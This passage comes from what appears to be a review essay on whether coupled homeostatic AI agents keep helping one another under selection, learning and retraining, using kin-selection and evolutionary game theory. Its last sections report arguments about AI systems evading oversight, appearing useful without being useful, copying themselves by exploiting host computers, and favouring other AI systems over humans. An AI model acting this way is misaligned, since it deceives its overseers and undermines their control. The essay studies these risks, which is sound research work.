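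Competition can also harm those who do not help. In *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions*, two non-altruists each lose d when they meet. In the simplest case, this relaxes Hamilton's rule to rb > c − d. With r = 0.25, b = 3 and c = 1, helping fails if d = 0 but succeeds if d > 0.25. Taylor's selfish females face no such penalty, so the two results are compatible. A capped food supply would probably harm coupled agents less if selfish agents wasted much of their energy fighting over it.

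### Good years and bad years

So far the supply has been small but steady. Kennedy, Higginson and colleagues (2018), in *Altruism in a volatile world*, rewrote Hamilton's rule for environments that change unpredictably. An extra offspring is worth more in a bad year, when competitors have few, because it makes up a larger share of the next generation. Help that gives relatives more offspring in bad years can therefore spread a gene even if it adds little to their average. When help affects only averages and swings, the rule becomes

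r(b + v·bᵥ) > c + v·cᵥ

Here b and c are the usual effects on average numbers of offspring. The new benefit, bᵥ, is how much help reduces the variability of the recipient's output, and cᵥ is any increase in the variability of the helper's own output. Both are multiplied by v, which measures how much the average output of the whole population varies across states of the environment. If v is zero, the rule reduces to Hamilton's original rule.

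In one of Kennedy and colleagues' examples, an individual without help has four offspring in a good year and one in a bad year. A recipient of help has 1.5 more offspring in a bad year but 0.2 fewer in a good one, and the helper loses 0.5 in either. If good and bad years are equally common, the average benefit b is 0.65. With relatedness r of 0.5, rb is 0.325, which is less than the cost of 0.5, so helping should decline on averages alone.

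Applying the rule to these numbers gives the opposite answer. The population's variability, v, is 0.6 and help reduces the recipient's swings by 0.85, so the left side is 0.58. The reason is easier to see one year at a time. In a good year, the effects on recipient and helper add up to a loss of 0.6, or 15 percent of the average output of four. In a bad year, they add up to a gain of 0.25, or 25 percent of the average output of one.

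This advantage shrinks as helpers become common. If everyone helps, output is 3.3 in a good year and 2 in a bad one, so v falls to about 0.25 and the left side of the rule to about 0.43. A selfish variant can then invade. By the same arithmetic, the population would settle at about half helpers, so neither type is evolutionarily stable by itself. Kennedy and colleagues also find such mixtures, though they note that strong fluctuations in the frequency of the two types can destroy the balance.

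"Coupling strength and relatedness" then adds a flexible type that helps only when it judges the year to be bad, and that has 0.1 fewer offspring because of this ability. If its judgment is always right, it outcompetes constant helpers. If it is right only three quarters of the time, or if flexibility reduces offspring by 0.3, constant helpers can invade.

Kennedy and colleagues do not discuss coupled homeostatic agents, but such an agent resembles the flexible type because it helps in response to its partner's need. It would have to estimate that need accurately without using much energy. In a bad year, the helper is hungry too. With a squared drive and a weight below 1, a general shortage raises the weight required for helping, so the agent may stop helping in the years when its help would do most for its genes. The evolutionary advantage is also sensitive to the helper's loss. In the example,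 helping would no longer spread from rarity if that loss in bad years rose from 0.5 to just over 0.6.

Hard times must also affect much of the population at once. If they strike individuals independently and everyone competes in a single population, average output barely changes and v is near zero. Yoshida and Man's field is closer to this case, because accidents disable individual agents. Selection could still favor rescuing a partner there under the ordinary rule, but steadying the partner's energy would bring no extra advantage.

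Evidence from animals partly fits this theory. Shen and Rubenstein find that cooperative starlings tend to live where rainfall varies greatly, while cooperative hornbills mostly live in stable places. Among birds and mammals generally, cooperative breeders are more common in fluctuating environments than other species are. Steadier output is one possible reason, but helpers may instead be more useful when conditions are harsh, or animals may form larger groups in bad years and separate in good ones. Pied kingfisher helpers raise breeding success more at Lake Victoria, where fish are harder to catch and less nourishing, than at Lake Naivasha. This fits the idea that helpers are more useful in harsh conditions, although the difference between the lakes is constant rather than a fluctuation over time.

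Guindre-Parker and Rubenstein (2018), in *Multiple benefits of alloparental care in a fluctuating environment*, compared harsh and benign years for superb starlings. Nests with more helpers produced more fledglings, and the helpers also reduced the mothers' workload. The researchers interpret this as support for the view that helpers protect breeding in harsh years and sustain it in benign ones. This differs somewhat from Kennedy and colleagues' mechanism, because helpers that add young in good years raise the average and may even increase the variation between years.

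*Family living sets the stage for cooperative breeding and ecological resilience* finds that cooperatively breeding birds tend to live where environmental productivity varies strongly within a year. This variation also differs from the kind that v measures, because a bird that lives through several good and bad seasons averages over much of it in its lifetime. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that long generations and repeated breeding lower v. They used published figures on Galápagos mockingbirds to show that helping could evolve there even if the helper lost as many offspring as the recipient gained, but they assumed the size of that effect rather than measuring it. They expect clearer evidence from social microbes, which have short generations, live among competing clones, and can protect one another from a changing environment by building biofilms.

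## Whether helping survives in larger populations

The homeostatic coupling experiments by Yoshida and Man and by Sanyal all used two agents. No published experiment seems to couple three or more homeostatic agents, so predictions for larger groups have to come from calculation, game theory and experiments with other kinds of learning agents.

### Dividing weight among partners

With several partners, the obvious extension of the coupled drive is

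Dᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ·Dⱼ

where Dᵢ is agent i's own drive, Dⱼ is the drive of partner j, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that i puts on j. The designer has to decide what happens to the weights when another partner joins.

One option is to give each partner's hunger a fixed weight. If that weight is 0.5 and an agent has 20 partners as hungry as itself, its own hunger makes up only 1/11 of its total drive. This matters little when the agent has a single meal to give, because it still compares half of one partner's relief with its own. But if an act relieves all partners at once, the agent could deplete itself for very small gains to each. It would give up one unit of its own relief to bring each of 20 partners slightly more than 0.1 units, or each of 100 partners slightly more than 0.02.

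An agent in a large group may also struggle to learn from such a drive, since it would not cause most of the changes in its reward. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, describe this problem in agents that share a team reward, some of which become "lazy". Sanyal's controller would have a further difficulty, because it subtracts a multiple of the coupled distress from its estimate of its own energy, and the result cannot go below zero. With enough hungry partners, the estimate would stay at zero even after the agent fed one of them. The score would still change, because the coupled distress is also a separate term in it.

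The alternative is to fix the total weight and divide it equally among the partners. This protects the agent's own needs but can make it refuse to help in odd cases. In the earlier example with a squared drive, a helper with a deficit of 0.3 needed a weight above 1/3 to feed a partner with a deficit of 0.8, so a total of 0.5 is enough with one partner. When a second partner arrives, each gets a weight of 0.25 and the helper eats the meal itself, even if the newcomer is full. With ten partners, the helper feeds the hungry one only if its own deficit is below about 0.09.

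Willis and colleagues use a fixed total in a scheme that they call reward exchange. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents, so its weight on each of them, relative to its own reward, is

w = (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s)

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calculates the largest share of their rewards that players can keep while still preferring to cooperate. It is 3/4 in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma and 3/5 in two three-player versions. By the formula above, both shares correspond to a weight of 1/3 per partner, so players in the larger games have to give away more only because each has more partners. In one of the three-player games, which is cyclical, players can keep 3/4 if they can divide their transfers unequally. A designer with a fixed total weight to distribute might therefore do better to concentrate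 it on the partners that each agent's choices affect most.

### When the group shares the benefit

A larger group can also dilute the benefit of an act. In a public-goods game, each of n agents can keep one unit or contribute it. The game multiplies the contributions by R and divides the result equally among all n agents, whether or not they contributed. A contributor gives up one unit and gets back R/n, while each of the others gains R/n. With payoffs in place of drive, a coupled agent contributes if w(n − 1)R/n is greater than 1 − R/n, or

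w > (n/R − 1) / (n − 1)

With R = 3, the weight on each partner must exceed 0.11 in a group of four and 0.33 in a group of 100. The threshold never rises above 1/R, so a weight of 0.5 per partner is enough in a group of any size if R is at least 2. A fixed total weight split among all partners works much less well in large groups, because the total must exceed 1/3 in the group of four and 32 in the group of 100. In a similar game, Willis and colleagues find that agents contribute only if they keep less than R/n of their own reward, which is 75 percent in the group of four and 3 percent in the group of 100.

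Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, reach the same threshold from a different definition. They add α times the whole group's payoff to each player's own payoff, and look for the smallest α at which the best outcome for the group is a Nash equilibrium. For the public-goods game, this α is (1 − R/n)/(R − 1). Since the group's payoff includes the player's own, α is equivalent to a coupling weight of α/(1 + α), which gives the inequality above. They note that people in experiments also free ride more in larger groups and less when the multiplier is higher.

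But a larger group makes cooperation easier to motivate in the n-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a cooperator loses c once and gives b to every other player. The required weight is c/(b(n − 1)), so with b = 3 and c = 1, it falls from 1/3 for two players to 1/27 for ten. A warning call might work like this, since an extra listener does not make it less useful to the rest. Sharing a meal does not, because each extra eater leaves less for the others.

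Common resources are the hardest case. Apt and Schäfer find that no finite α makes the group's best outcome an equilibrium in the Tragedy of the Commons, where players overuse a shared resource. In terms of coupling, no weight below 1 is enough, although a weight close to 1 may lead to an outcome nearly as good.

Willis and colleagues observed such a collapse in learning agents that have no homeostatic drive. Up to seven agents pick apples from six patches. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain, and an empty patch never recovers. The researchers first trained a single agent, then added others one at a time, and each agent learned only from its own reward. In all five training runs, groups of two to four kept the patches productive, but groups of five to seven stripped them bare. The researchers explain that an agent keeps every extra apple it picks but bears only part of the lost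 regrowth, and that this part shrinks as the group grows.

They then introduced reward exchange in the full groups and increased the amount exchanged in steps. In one of their seven-agent games, total reward averaged 208 when each agent put a weight of 0.2 on each of the others, 295 at a weight of 1/3, and 540 at 0.4. Weights of 0.5 and 0.6 did not improve it further. Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5 would therefore have been enough in this game if applied to every partner, but not if divided among all six. The jump between 1/3 and 0.4 is only a rough estimate, because each setting had only five runs and they varied widely at the lower weights.

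### Many possible rescuers

A rescue can fail in a large group even when every agent has a weight high enough to attempt it alone. Suppose n agents notice an injured one, any of them could rescue it, and each decides without knowing what the others will do. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, after Diekmann (1985). *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) treats it as one of a family of threshold games, in which a group gets a fixed benefit once enough members contribute.

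A rescue relieves the injured agent by b and reduces the rescuer's own relief by c. Each bystander gains wb if anyone performs the rescue, but only the rescuer loses c. If c is half of wb, a lone bystander always helps.

With two or more, it would be best for one of them always to go and the rest to stay. Identical agents with no way to choose a volunteer may instead all help with the same probability. For that to be an equilibrium, helping and waiting must be equally good, which means that the chance that none of the other n − 1 agents helps must equal c/(wb). The chance that nobody at all helps is then

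(c/(wb))^(n/(n−1))

When c is half of wb, the probability that no one helps is 0.25 with two bystanders, 0.35 with three and 0.46 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the group grows. These figures are a new calculation for coupled agents. Each agent's chance of helping drops from 0.5 in a group of two to about 0.07 in a group of ten, because one rescuer makes a second unnecessary.

Coupling the bystanders to each other as well would not change the result. Each would then also register the others' losses from a rescue, but its decision cannot alter theirs when everyone acts at once. Doubling w, the weight on the injured agent, lowers the chance of failure to 0.06 for two bystanders and to at most 0.25 for larger groups. If the designer instead divides a fixed total weight among all of an agent's partners, adding a second bystander halves the first one's weight on the injured agent. Then wb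 no longer exceeds c, so neither bystander helps.

Differences in hunger and position could solve much of this problem. The best-fed bystander has the least to lose by helping, and the nearest has the shortest trip, so either could become the usual rescuer if the others can see who it is. If ten agents shared one network, as Yoshida and Man's two field agents did, they would all have the same policy, but position or hunger could still determine which one helps if each agent observed enough about the others.

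If a rescue takes two agents, however, a lone helper ends up worse off and rescues no one. Staying put is then best whenever no one else is going to help, and no increase in the weight w can remove that equilibrium. The agents would need some way to start helping together.

### Relatedness in large groups

Suppose now that selection acts on the weights. Alger and Weibull give the assortment under random matching in a population of N as

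σ = −1 / (N − 1)

For example, if four of eight agents carry a trait, three of a carrier's seven possible partners are also carriers, compared with four of seven for a non-carrier. The difference between these fractions is −1/7, or about −0.14. In a population of 100, it is only about −0.01.

A hidden weight evolves towards σ, so selection in a very small, randomly mixed population favours slight spite. With only two agents, σ is −1, and an agent gains as much from its partner's loss as from its own success, because it only has to outdo that partner. A pair that shares food well in training is therefore a poor model of how selection would change coupling. A larger population weakens the selection for spite, but the stable weight rises no higher than zero while partners meet at random.

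A positive weight therefore needs positive assortment, which becomes harder to maintain as groups grow. In Taylor's patch model, relatedness is 0.64 on patches of four females if nine in ten daughters stay. The same formula gives 0.22 for patches of 20 and 0.05 for patches of 100. The whole population can be large without lowering relatedness if individuals interact mostly with a few neighbours.

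### A few neighbours in a large network

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, work out how few neighbours that has to be. Each individual in their model occupies one point in a fixed network and has k neighbours. A cooperator pays c for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains b. A defector pays nothing. At each step a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with the fitter ones more likely to succeed. If a single cooperator starts in a population of N, selection favours cooperation when the chance that its type eventually takes over is greater than 1/N, the chance for a mutation with no effect. This happens when

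b/c > k

To see why, consider a cooperator and a defector next to the same empty place. Offspring settle beside their parents, so cooperators tend to cluster. On average, the cooperator has one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than the defector has. It therefore receives b more but loses ck by helping everyone around it, so it has the advantage only if b is greater than ck.

The rule b/c > k does not depend on the population size N, provided N is much larger than the number of neighbours k. On a square grid where everyone has four neighbours, a trait with b/c = 5 should be able to spread among a million individuals. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule in simulated populations of 100 and 500. The rule fitted better in the larger populations, and b/c sometimes had to be somewhat higher than k. If everyone neighbours everyone else, selection opposes cooperators however large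 the benefit.

Ohtsuki and colleagues compare the rule with Hamilton's, treating the number of neighbours as an inverse measure of relatedness. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* makes the same comparison, with r = 1/k. The match is not exact if r is measured as a regression slope, because one extra cooperator among k − 1 neighbours makes the slope 1/(k − 1). On the square grid, r would then be 1/3, and rb > c would require only b/c > 3. The actual requirement is b/c > 4, because the two competitors share one neighbour, the individual that has just died, and its help gave neither an advantage over the other.

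The rule can also guide the choice of coupling weights if a unit of drive is worth the same fitness to everyone, although Ohtsuki and colleagues do not discuss coupling. Agents with a weight of 0.5 on each neighbour help whenever b/c is above 2. If b/c is 3, selection removes these agents on the square grid but favours them on a ring, where each has two neighbours. If the designer instead divides a total weight of 1 equally among the neighbours, each gets 1/k, and the agent helps exactly when b/c > k. Agents with more neighbours then need a higher b/c before they help, which matches the condition for selection to favour helping in this model.

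### How much depends on who replaces whom

The result depends on the order of births and deaths. Ohtsuki and colleagues find that selection never favours cooperation when an individual first reproduces, with fitter ones more likely to do so, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. Competition is now between a neighbouring cooperator and defector, so the defector benefits directly from its rival's help. Both have the same number of cooperating neighbours on average, but only the cooperator loses fitness by helping. If individuals instead keep their own behaviour or imitate a neighbour, depending on how successful each is, selection favours cooperation only when b/c > k + 2.

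A developer could pick either procedure without realising that the choice affects helping. A developer who removes a random agent and then copies one of its more successful neighbours into the gap is using the procedure that allows helping. Copying a successful agent first and then overwriting a random neighbour is the procedure that rules it out, even with the same agents on the same network.

*Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs* (2023) models a network in which each point holds a whole subpopulation. Individuals cooperate within their subpopulation, and birth, death and migration happen independently. Selection never favours cooperation in this model, however many neighbouring subpopulations there are. Having fewer neighbours therefore protects helping only when individuals also compete for places in a particular way.

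The original rule has held up well within its assumptions. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) describes the first derivation as clever but nonrigorous, and *Voter Model Perturbations and Reaction Diffusion Equations* (2011) proves the rule for infinite lattices. Both works, like the original, assume weak selection, meaning that helping has only a small effect on total fitness, so they don't cover an agent that dies if it misses one meal.

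Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, allow connections to vary in strength, as long as each individual's connections add up to the same total. They replace k with an effective number of neighbours, so an individual with many acquaintances and a few close partners could count as having few neighbours. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, study games between more than two players, where payoffs need not be additive. Their approximations suggest that networks also promote cooperation in many of these games, compared with populations without spatial structure.

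Whether helping survives is harder to judge in networks with a few very well-connected individuals. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes simulations in which these hubs greatly increased cooperation. However, the simulations used each individual's total payoff, which favours cooperators with many neighbours. When other researchers divided the payoff by the number of neighbours, most of the increase disappeared.

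### Coupled players on a grid

Ohtsuki and colleagues' cooperators help unconditionally and have no coupling weight. Szabó and Szolnoki (2011) include one in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*. Their players sit on a square grid and play against their four nearest neighbours. Each player weights its own payoff by 1 − Q and its co-players' payoffs by Q, which corresponds to a coupling weight of w = Q/(1 − Q). No players are born or die. At each step, a random player reconsiders its choice and usually switches if that would raise its weighted payoff, given its neighbours' current choices. The payoff weighting comes from work by Grafen and Maynard Smith on contests between animal relatives, but here the modeller sets Q.

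In each game, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. Selfish players in a Prisoner's Dilemma all end up defecting, but at w = 0.5 a smaller range of payoffs leads to this outcome. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b, the boundaries that Szabó and Szolnoki derive reduce to the familiar wb > c (a calculation made here). The number of neighbours doesn't affect this condition, because a player loses c and provides b once for each neighbour.

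At w = 1, the population reaches the highest possible total payoff in every game studied, though not always with everyone cooperating. If T + S is greater than 2, a cooperator and a defector together get more than two cooperators do, and the players settle into a chessboard pattern of cooperators and defectors.

All the players have the same fixed weight, so these results show which weight benefits the group but not whether selection would maintain it. With w = 1 and b/c = 3, everyone on the grid would cooperate. But if the players also reproduced under Ohtsuki and colleagues' first procedure, selection would favour defectors, because b/c is less than 4.

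Raising the weight further can destroy cooperation that selfish players would have achieved. At Q = 1, players care only about their co-players, and Szabó and Szolnoki call the result the lovers' dilemma. They illustrate it with O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", in which a husband pawns his watch to buy combs for his wife's hair, while she sells her hair to buy a fob for his watch.

In an invented example, each partner gets 1 if both keep their possessions. If only one sells, the other gets a useful present worth 1.2 and the seller gets −0.5. If both sell, both get 0. Selfish partners keep their possessions, while partners who care only about each other both sell, because selling makes the other better off whatever the other does. On Szabó and Szolnoki's grid, the whole population would end up selling once w exceeded about 3.9.

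Two equally hungry homeostatic agents with weights above 1 could fall into a version of this with food. Each would rather the other ate, so if they could hand a meal back and forth, neither might eat it. Yoshida and Man's food-sharing and grid tasks prevent this because a meal the possessor passes directly increases its partner's energy.

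## Selfish variants, selection and retraining

Nothing in Szabó and Szolnoki's model can change a player's weight, but an artificial agent's offspring may inherit a lower one, a developer may train the agent further on another task, or users may prefer a version without coupling. Whether helping lasts depends on which of these happens, because these processes copy and score different things.

| Process | Copied | Scored | Can w change? |
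|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction with inherited weights | Each agent's program, with mutations | Number of surviving copies | Yes, from parent to offspring |
| Reinforcement learning under a fixed coupled reward | Nothing; the agent's policy changes in place | The fall in D_self + w·D_partner | No |
| Retraining on a new objective | The trained network, as a starting point | The new objective | Yes, if training can reach it or the objective omits it |
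| Choice among versions | Whole versions | Whatever developers or users value | Not within a version, but versions with another w can replace it |

### How fast a selfish variant spreads

Suppose that every agent leaves 10 offspring if nobody helps. A helper gives its partner 3 more and loses 1 itself, partners meet at random, and offspring inherit their parent's coupling weight. If a share p of the population helps, helpers average 9 + 3p offspring and selfish variants average 10 + 3p. (These figures and the ones that follow from them are new calculations.)

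If helpers start at 99 percent of the population, they still make up 95 percent after 20 generations and 79 percent after 40, but they fall below half in the 56th generation and to 1 percent by about the 102nd. The average number of offspring falls from almost 12 to about 10, so the selfish agents end up worse off than the helpers they replaced. A developer who checked such a population after 20 generations could easily conclude that helping was stable.

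When the assortment σ is 0.4, a helper meets another helper with probability 0.4 + 0.6p, and a selfish agent meets one with probability 0.6p. Helpers then average 10.2 + 1.8p offspring and selfish agents average 10 + 1.8p, so helpers lead by 0.2 at every frequency. This lead equals rb − c = 0.4 × 3 − 1.

Selection now works against selfish agents, but it is much weaker than before because the gap is 0.2 offspring instead of 1. A selfish variant that starts at 1 percent of the population takes about 40 generations to fall to half a percent. If mutation also removes the coupling from one offspring in a thousand, selfish agents settle at around 6 percent. Helping can therefore be evolutionarily stable in a population that always contains some agents that don't help.

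### Feeding that evolved without a coupling weight

Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, ran this kind of selection on a population of up to 2,500 artificial agents, living on a grid of 100 by 100 squares where plants grow at random. Each agent is controlled by a small neural network that stays the same throughout the agent's life, so behaviour can change only between generations.

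An agent is born with 65 units of energy. It loses 0.1 at each step and another 1 for every action, gains 20 from a plant, and dies when its energy falls below zero. Once it has 85 units, it can spend 30 on an offspring, which receives a copy of its network with small random changes. It can also give one plant's worth of energy to an agent directly in front of it. A lineage grows if its members live long enough to reproduce, and agents receive no score.

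These agents have an energy store to maintain but no coupling weight. They can see which neighbours are infants (younger than 100 steps) and which are their own offspring. Taylor-Davies and colleagues take r to be close to 1 because an offspring is nearly a copy of its parent. Feeding one's offspring should therefore spread if b is greater than c. To raise b, the researchers made infancy harder. In different simulations, infants got less energy from each plant, often failed to eat, or often failed to move. They ran 20 simulations of 500,000 steps at each setting.

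Agents fed others more when the food did more to lengthen infants' lives, and they directed more of it to their own offspring. Simulations with more selective feeding had much more feeding overall, and selectivity accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the amount of feeding. The estimated benefit to infants accounted for only 25 percent of the variation in the logarithm of that amount. That estimate is open to question because it comes from comparing the lifespans of infants that received food with those of infants that did not. A parent on a rich patch may be more likely to feed its offspring, and the offspring may be more likely to survive even without being fed.

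The researchers then removed the signal that marks an agent's own offspring and, in separate runs, placed newborns on random squares. Both changes weakened the link between benefit and feeding, but random placement weakened it more. Staying near the parent therefore seems to have directed food to relatives more effectively than recognition did.

In Taylor's patch model, keeping relatives together achieves nothing, because they compete for the same breeding places. The limit of 2,500 agents in this simulation applies to the whole grid, so when the grid is full, an extra infant may take a breeding opportunity from a stranger far away. That may be why proximity worked here, although relatives still competed for nearby plants. (Taylor-Davies and colleagues do not test this explanation.)

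Feeding one's own offspring is also among the easiest forms of helping for selection to favour. It may not be altruism by West and colleagues' definition if one counts only surviving offspring. The experiment shows that feeding can evolve among agents with an energy budget even when it uses up the feeder's energy, but it does not suggest that a weight on an unrelated partner would last.

### Rewards that selection can change

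*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to a heritable coupling weight. Its agents learn by reinforcement, and each agent's reward is its own score plus a term that a tiny neural network, the reward network, calculates from all the players' recent or expected scores. Through this term, another player's success can raise or lower an agent's reward, which is roughly what w does. Learning changes the policy, and selection changes the reward network more slowly. As in the economists' indirect evolutionary approach, selection depends only on the score.

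Groups of five agents, drawn from a population of 50, play one of two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted aquifer, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly where few remain, so the group gets fewer apples overall if everyone picks as fast as possible. Players can also fine each other.

Groups without reward networks scored a total of 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest. When agents inherited their own reward networks and met at random, they did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward networks tended to evolve selfishly.

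The researchers then grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been. They ranked agents in Cleanup by the time spent cleaning, and in Harvest by how far their scores fell below the group's average. Scores became very high, but only if the agents also had reward networks. Grouping alone produced scores no better than the baseline, perhaps because each agent kept learning only from its own score.

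In another arrangement, all five players in a game used the same reward network, and the researchers scored that network on the group's total. This worked about as well as grouping cooperators together, even though the researchers still drew the players at random. Wang and colleagues compare the method to selection between groups. It is also a case of perfect assortment, because a selfish reward network never meets a generous one that it could exploit. The group's total is then just the sum of what the network's carriers earn. (This reading is not theirs.)

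All the agents knew one another's rewards perfectly, which agents that infer hunger from outward signs would not. The evolved reward networks also differed between the games. In Cleanup, rewarding an agent for the others' success was enough, whereas Harvest seemed to need a more complicated rule to keep agents from taking too much. A single positive w might therefore work well in one environment and badly in another.

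### Learning under a fixed weight

Agents in the homeostatic coupling experiments do not reproduce. Yoshida and Man's training changes the policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, while w stays at 0.5 in the reward calculation. With b = 3 and c = 1, now measured in units of drive, helping earns the agent 0.5 more than refusing. Learning therefore makes helping more frequent, even if r is zero and every other agent is selfish. If b and c had the same values in units of fitness, selection would eliminate helpers under random matching, so even a very long training run is no evidence that helping would survive selection.

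A developer could move from learning to selection without noticing. In population-based training, which Wang and colleagues used, many agents learn at the same time and the more successful ones replace the less successful. The replacements inherit settings such as the learning rate, with small random changes. Wang and colleagues remark that the parameters of a reward network can be thought of as more settings of this kind. If a developer made w one of these settings and ranked agents by their own energy, w would become heritable in a randomly mixed population. The individual reward networks evolved selfishly under essentially this arrangement.

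### Retraining on a new objective

Retraining can make an agent stop helping even if no selfish variant replaces it. Suppose the new objective counts only the agent's own drive, so that helping, which used to earn 0.5 more than refusing, now earns 1 less. In a simple model with one yes-or-no choice, where each update is proportional to the expected difference in reward, the agent drops from helping 99 percent of the time to 50 percent in half as many updates as it took to climb from 50 to 99. In this model, unlearning is faster than learning whenever w is below 2c/b, which is 2/3 here.

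Some new objectives may not directly affect helping. If the retraining task has no partner, no reward depends on passing food. The habit of helping might then persist, or it might fade because retraining changes other behaviour that relies on the same network connections.

Willis and colleagues' apple-picking agents give some evidence that policies change to fit a new objective, since the larger groups stopped stripping the patches once they had to exchange enough of their rewards. But this retraining increased the weight on others' rewards, and lowering it again after the agents had learned to cooperate would better test whether helping outlasts the reward for it.

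Developers also retrain language models by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Evidence about fine-tuning would apply only partly to homeostatic agents, because fine-tuning changes the same network that stores a language model's dispositions, whereas a coupling weight can be a separate number in the code.

Even coupled agents differ in where w is located. In Sanyal's controller, w affects every choice, so it would remain if a developer changed the task. In Yoshida and Man's agents, w is part of the reward calculation used in training, and the finished policy contains only the habits that this reward produced. If someone retrains the agent with an ordinary reward, no w remains to protect those habits.

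### Selection by developers and users

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between militaries will probably produce selfish AI systems, even if their developers don't intend it. By "selfish", he means that a system tends to spread its own information at the expense of others, whatever its motives. AI systems vary, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, these three conditions are enough for natural selection.

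An AI system that will never break the law has fewer options than one that merely tries not to get caught. The less constrained system will sometimes perform better, and companies that avoid it may lose business to companies that use it. If careful oversight also slows a company down, competition will tend to remove the oversight too.

Hendrycks then considers whether the mechanisms that support altruism in nature would protect humans. Reciprocity lasts only while humans have something to offer in return. Kin selection would favour AI systems that help one another rather than humans, because humans do not carry their information. He states Hamilton's condition the wrong way round, requiring the cost-benefit ratio to be greater than relatedness, but his argument depends only on relatedness between AI systems and humans being near zero. Selection between groups would favour groups of only AI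 systems once humans added nothing to mixed groups.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions also hold for dog breeding, which has made many breeds meek and obedient because people often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. They argue that selfishness depends on who controls reproduction, and that humans have controlled which AI systems get developed and released. They add that engineers copy ideas between lineages and make large deliberate changes, which makes the process less like natural selection. But domestication does not guarantee safety, since some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might want a lethal AI system.

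They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes a similar distinction made by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. In their "breeder" scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control.

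Breeding may not be safe either. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that developers will inevitably judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, a developer who tests 1,000 runs has a 90 percent chance of missing it. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers.

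In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also chose by outward traits for thousands of years, with no knowledge of genetics. He adds that a deployed language model's future copies do not depend on whether it deceives anyone. This may be true of a single conversation, but it seems less convincing for a whole version of the model. Hendrycks lists appearing useful without being useful among the traits that could spread. If users prefer a version with this trait, the developer may keep it and build on it.

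An agent's coupling weight is hard to judge from its behaviour alone. In Yoshida and Man's High/Low task, under the one-step rule, an agent that sees its partner's state makes the same choices at every weight between 0.1 and 1. A developer testing agents on this task could not distinguish w = 0.11 from w = 0.99, and might keep either. In an environment with squared drives, the agent with the lower weight could let its partner go hungry where the agent with the higher weight would feed it.

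Benefits to users can still support coupling as long as humans choose which versions to keep. If an agent's help makes users keep its version and pay for more copies, the version has a stake in those users, and selection can favor helping even at r = 0 if sb > c. Boudry and Friederich do not use the term "stake", but their domesticated dogs are an example, since dogs that please their owners have more puppies. The weakness, given Hendrycks's point about reciprocity, is that the stake lasts only as long as humans control the copying or have something else to offer.

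### Do identical copies protect one another?

A developer can run thousands of copies of the same agent. Because the copies share a program, r may be close to 1 and helping may be secure, depending on how the developer tests them.

Suppose a developer compares a coupled version with a selfish one, using the earlier numbers as test scores. If each version runs among its own copies, coupled agents average 12 and selfish agents 10, so the developer keeps the coupled version. If the developer mixes equal numbers of both and pairs them at random, coupled agents average 10.5 and selfish agents 11.5. The coupled agents are still identical copies of one another, but their help now reaches both versions equally, so r is zero in Hamilton's sense.

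The developer could also test each agent with a passive partner and record only the agent's own energy. In Sanyal's corridor, where helping used energy, this test would favour the uncoupled version. Copies of that version might do worse when working together, but that would not affect the score.

Relatedness between copies protects coupling only if copies mostly help other copies and the developer's score includes the benefit of that help. This relatedness does nothing for anyone who isn't a copy. Hendrycks expects AI systems to favour one another over humans because of their high relatedness.

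### Protecting the weight

One protection is to score groups instead of individuals. Suppose groups are formed at random and every member receives its group's average score. A helper that adds b to others and loses c then raises its own score by (b − c)/n, where n is the size of the group. With b = 3 and c = 1, that is 1 in a pair, 0.4 in a group of five and 0.02 in a group of 100. A selfish member gains nothing by not helping, because it gets the same score as the helpers in its group. Helping is therefore favoured even at r = 0 whenever b is greater than c, although in large groups the advantage may be too small to distinguish from luck.

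Wang and colleagues' results with shared reward networks support this approach, because cooperation lasted through training even though the researchers still copied policies according to individual scores. Under group scoring, however, a group can also raise its score by taking resources from other groups that draw on the same supply.

A designer might instead connect coupling to the agent's own self-regulation, so that an agent that lost its coupling would also lose some of its ability to regulate itself. With random matching, this protects the coupling weight if losing it lowers the agent's fitness by more than not helping raises it. In the population at the start of this section, the loss would have to exceed one offspring out of a baseline of 10.

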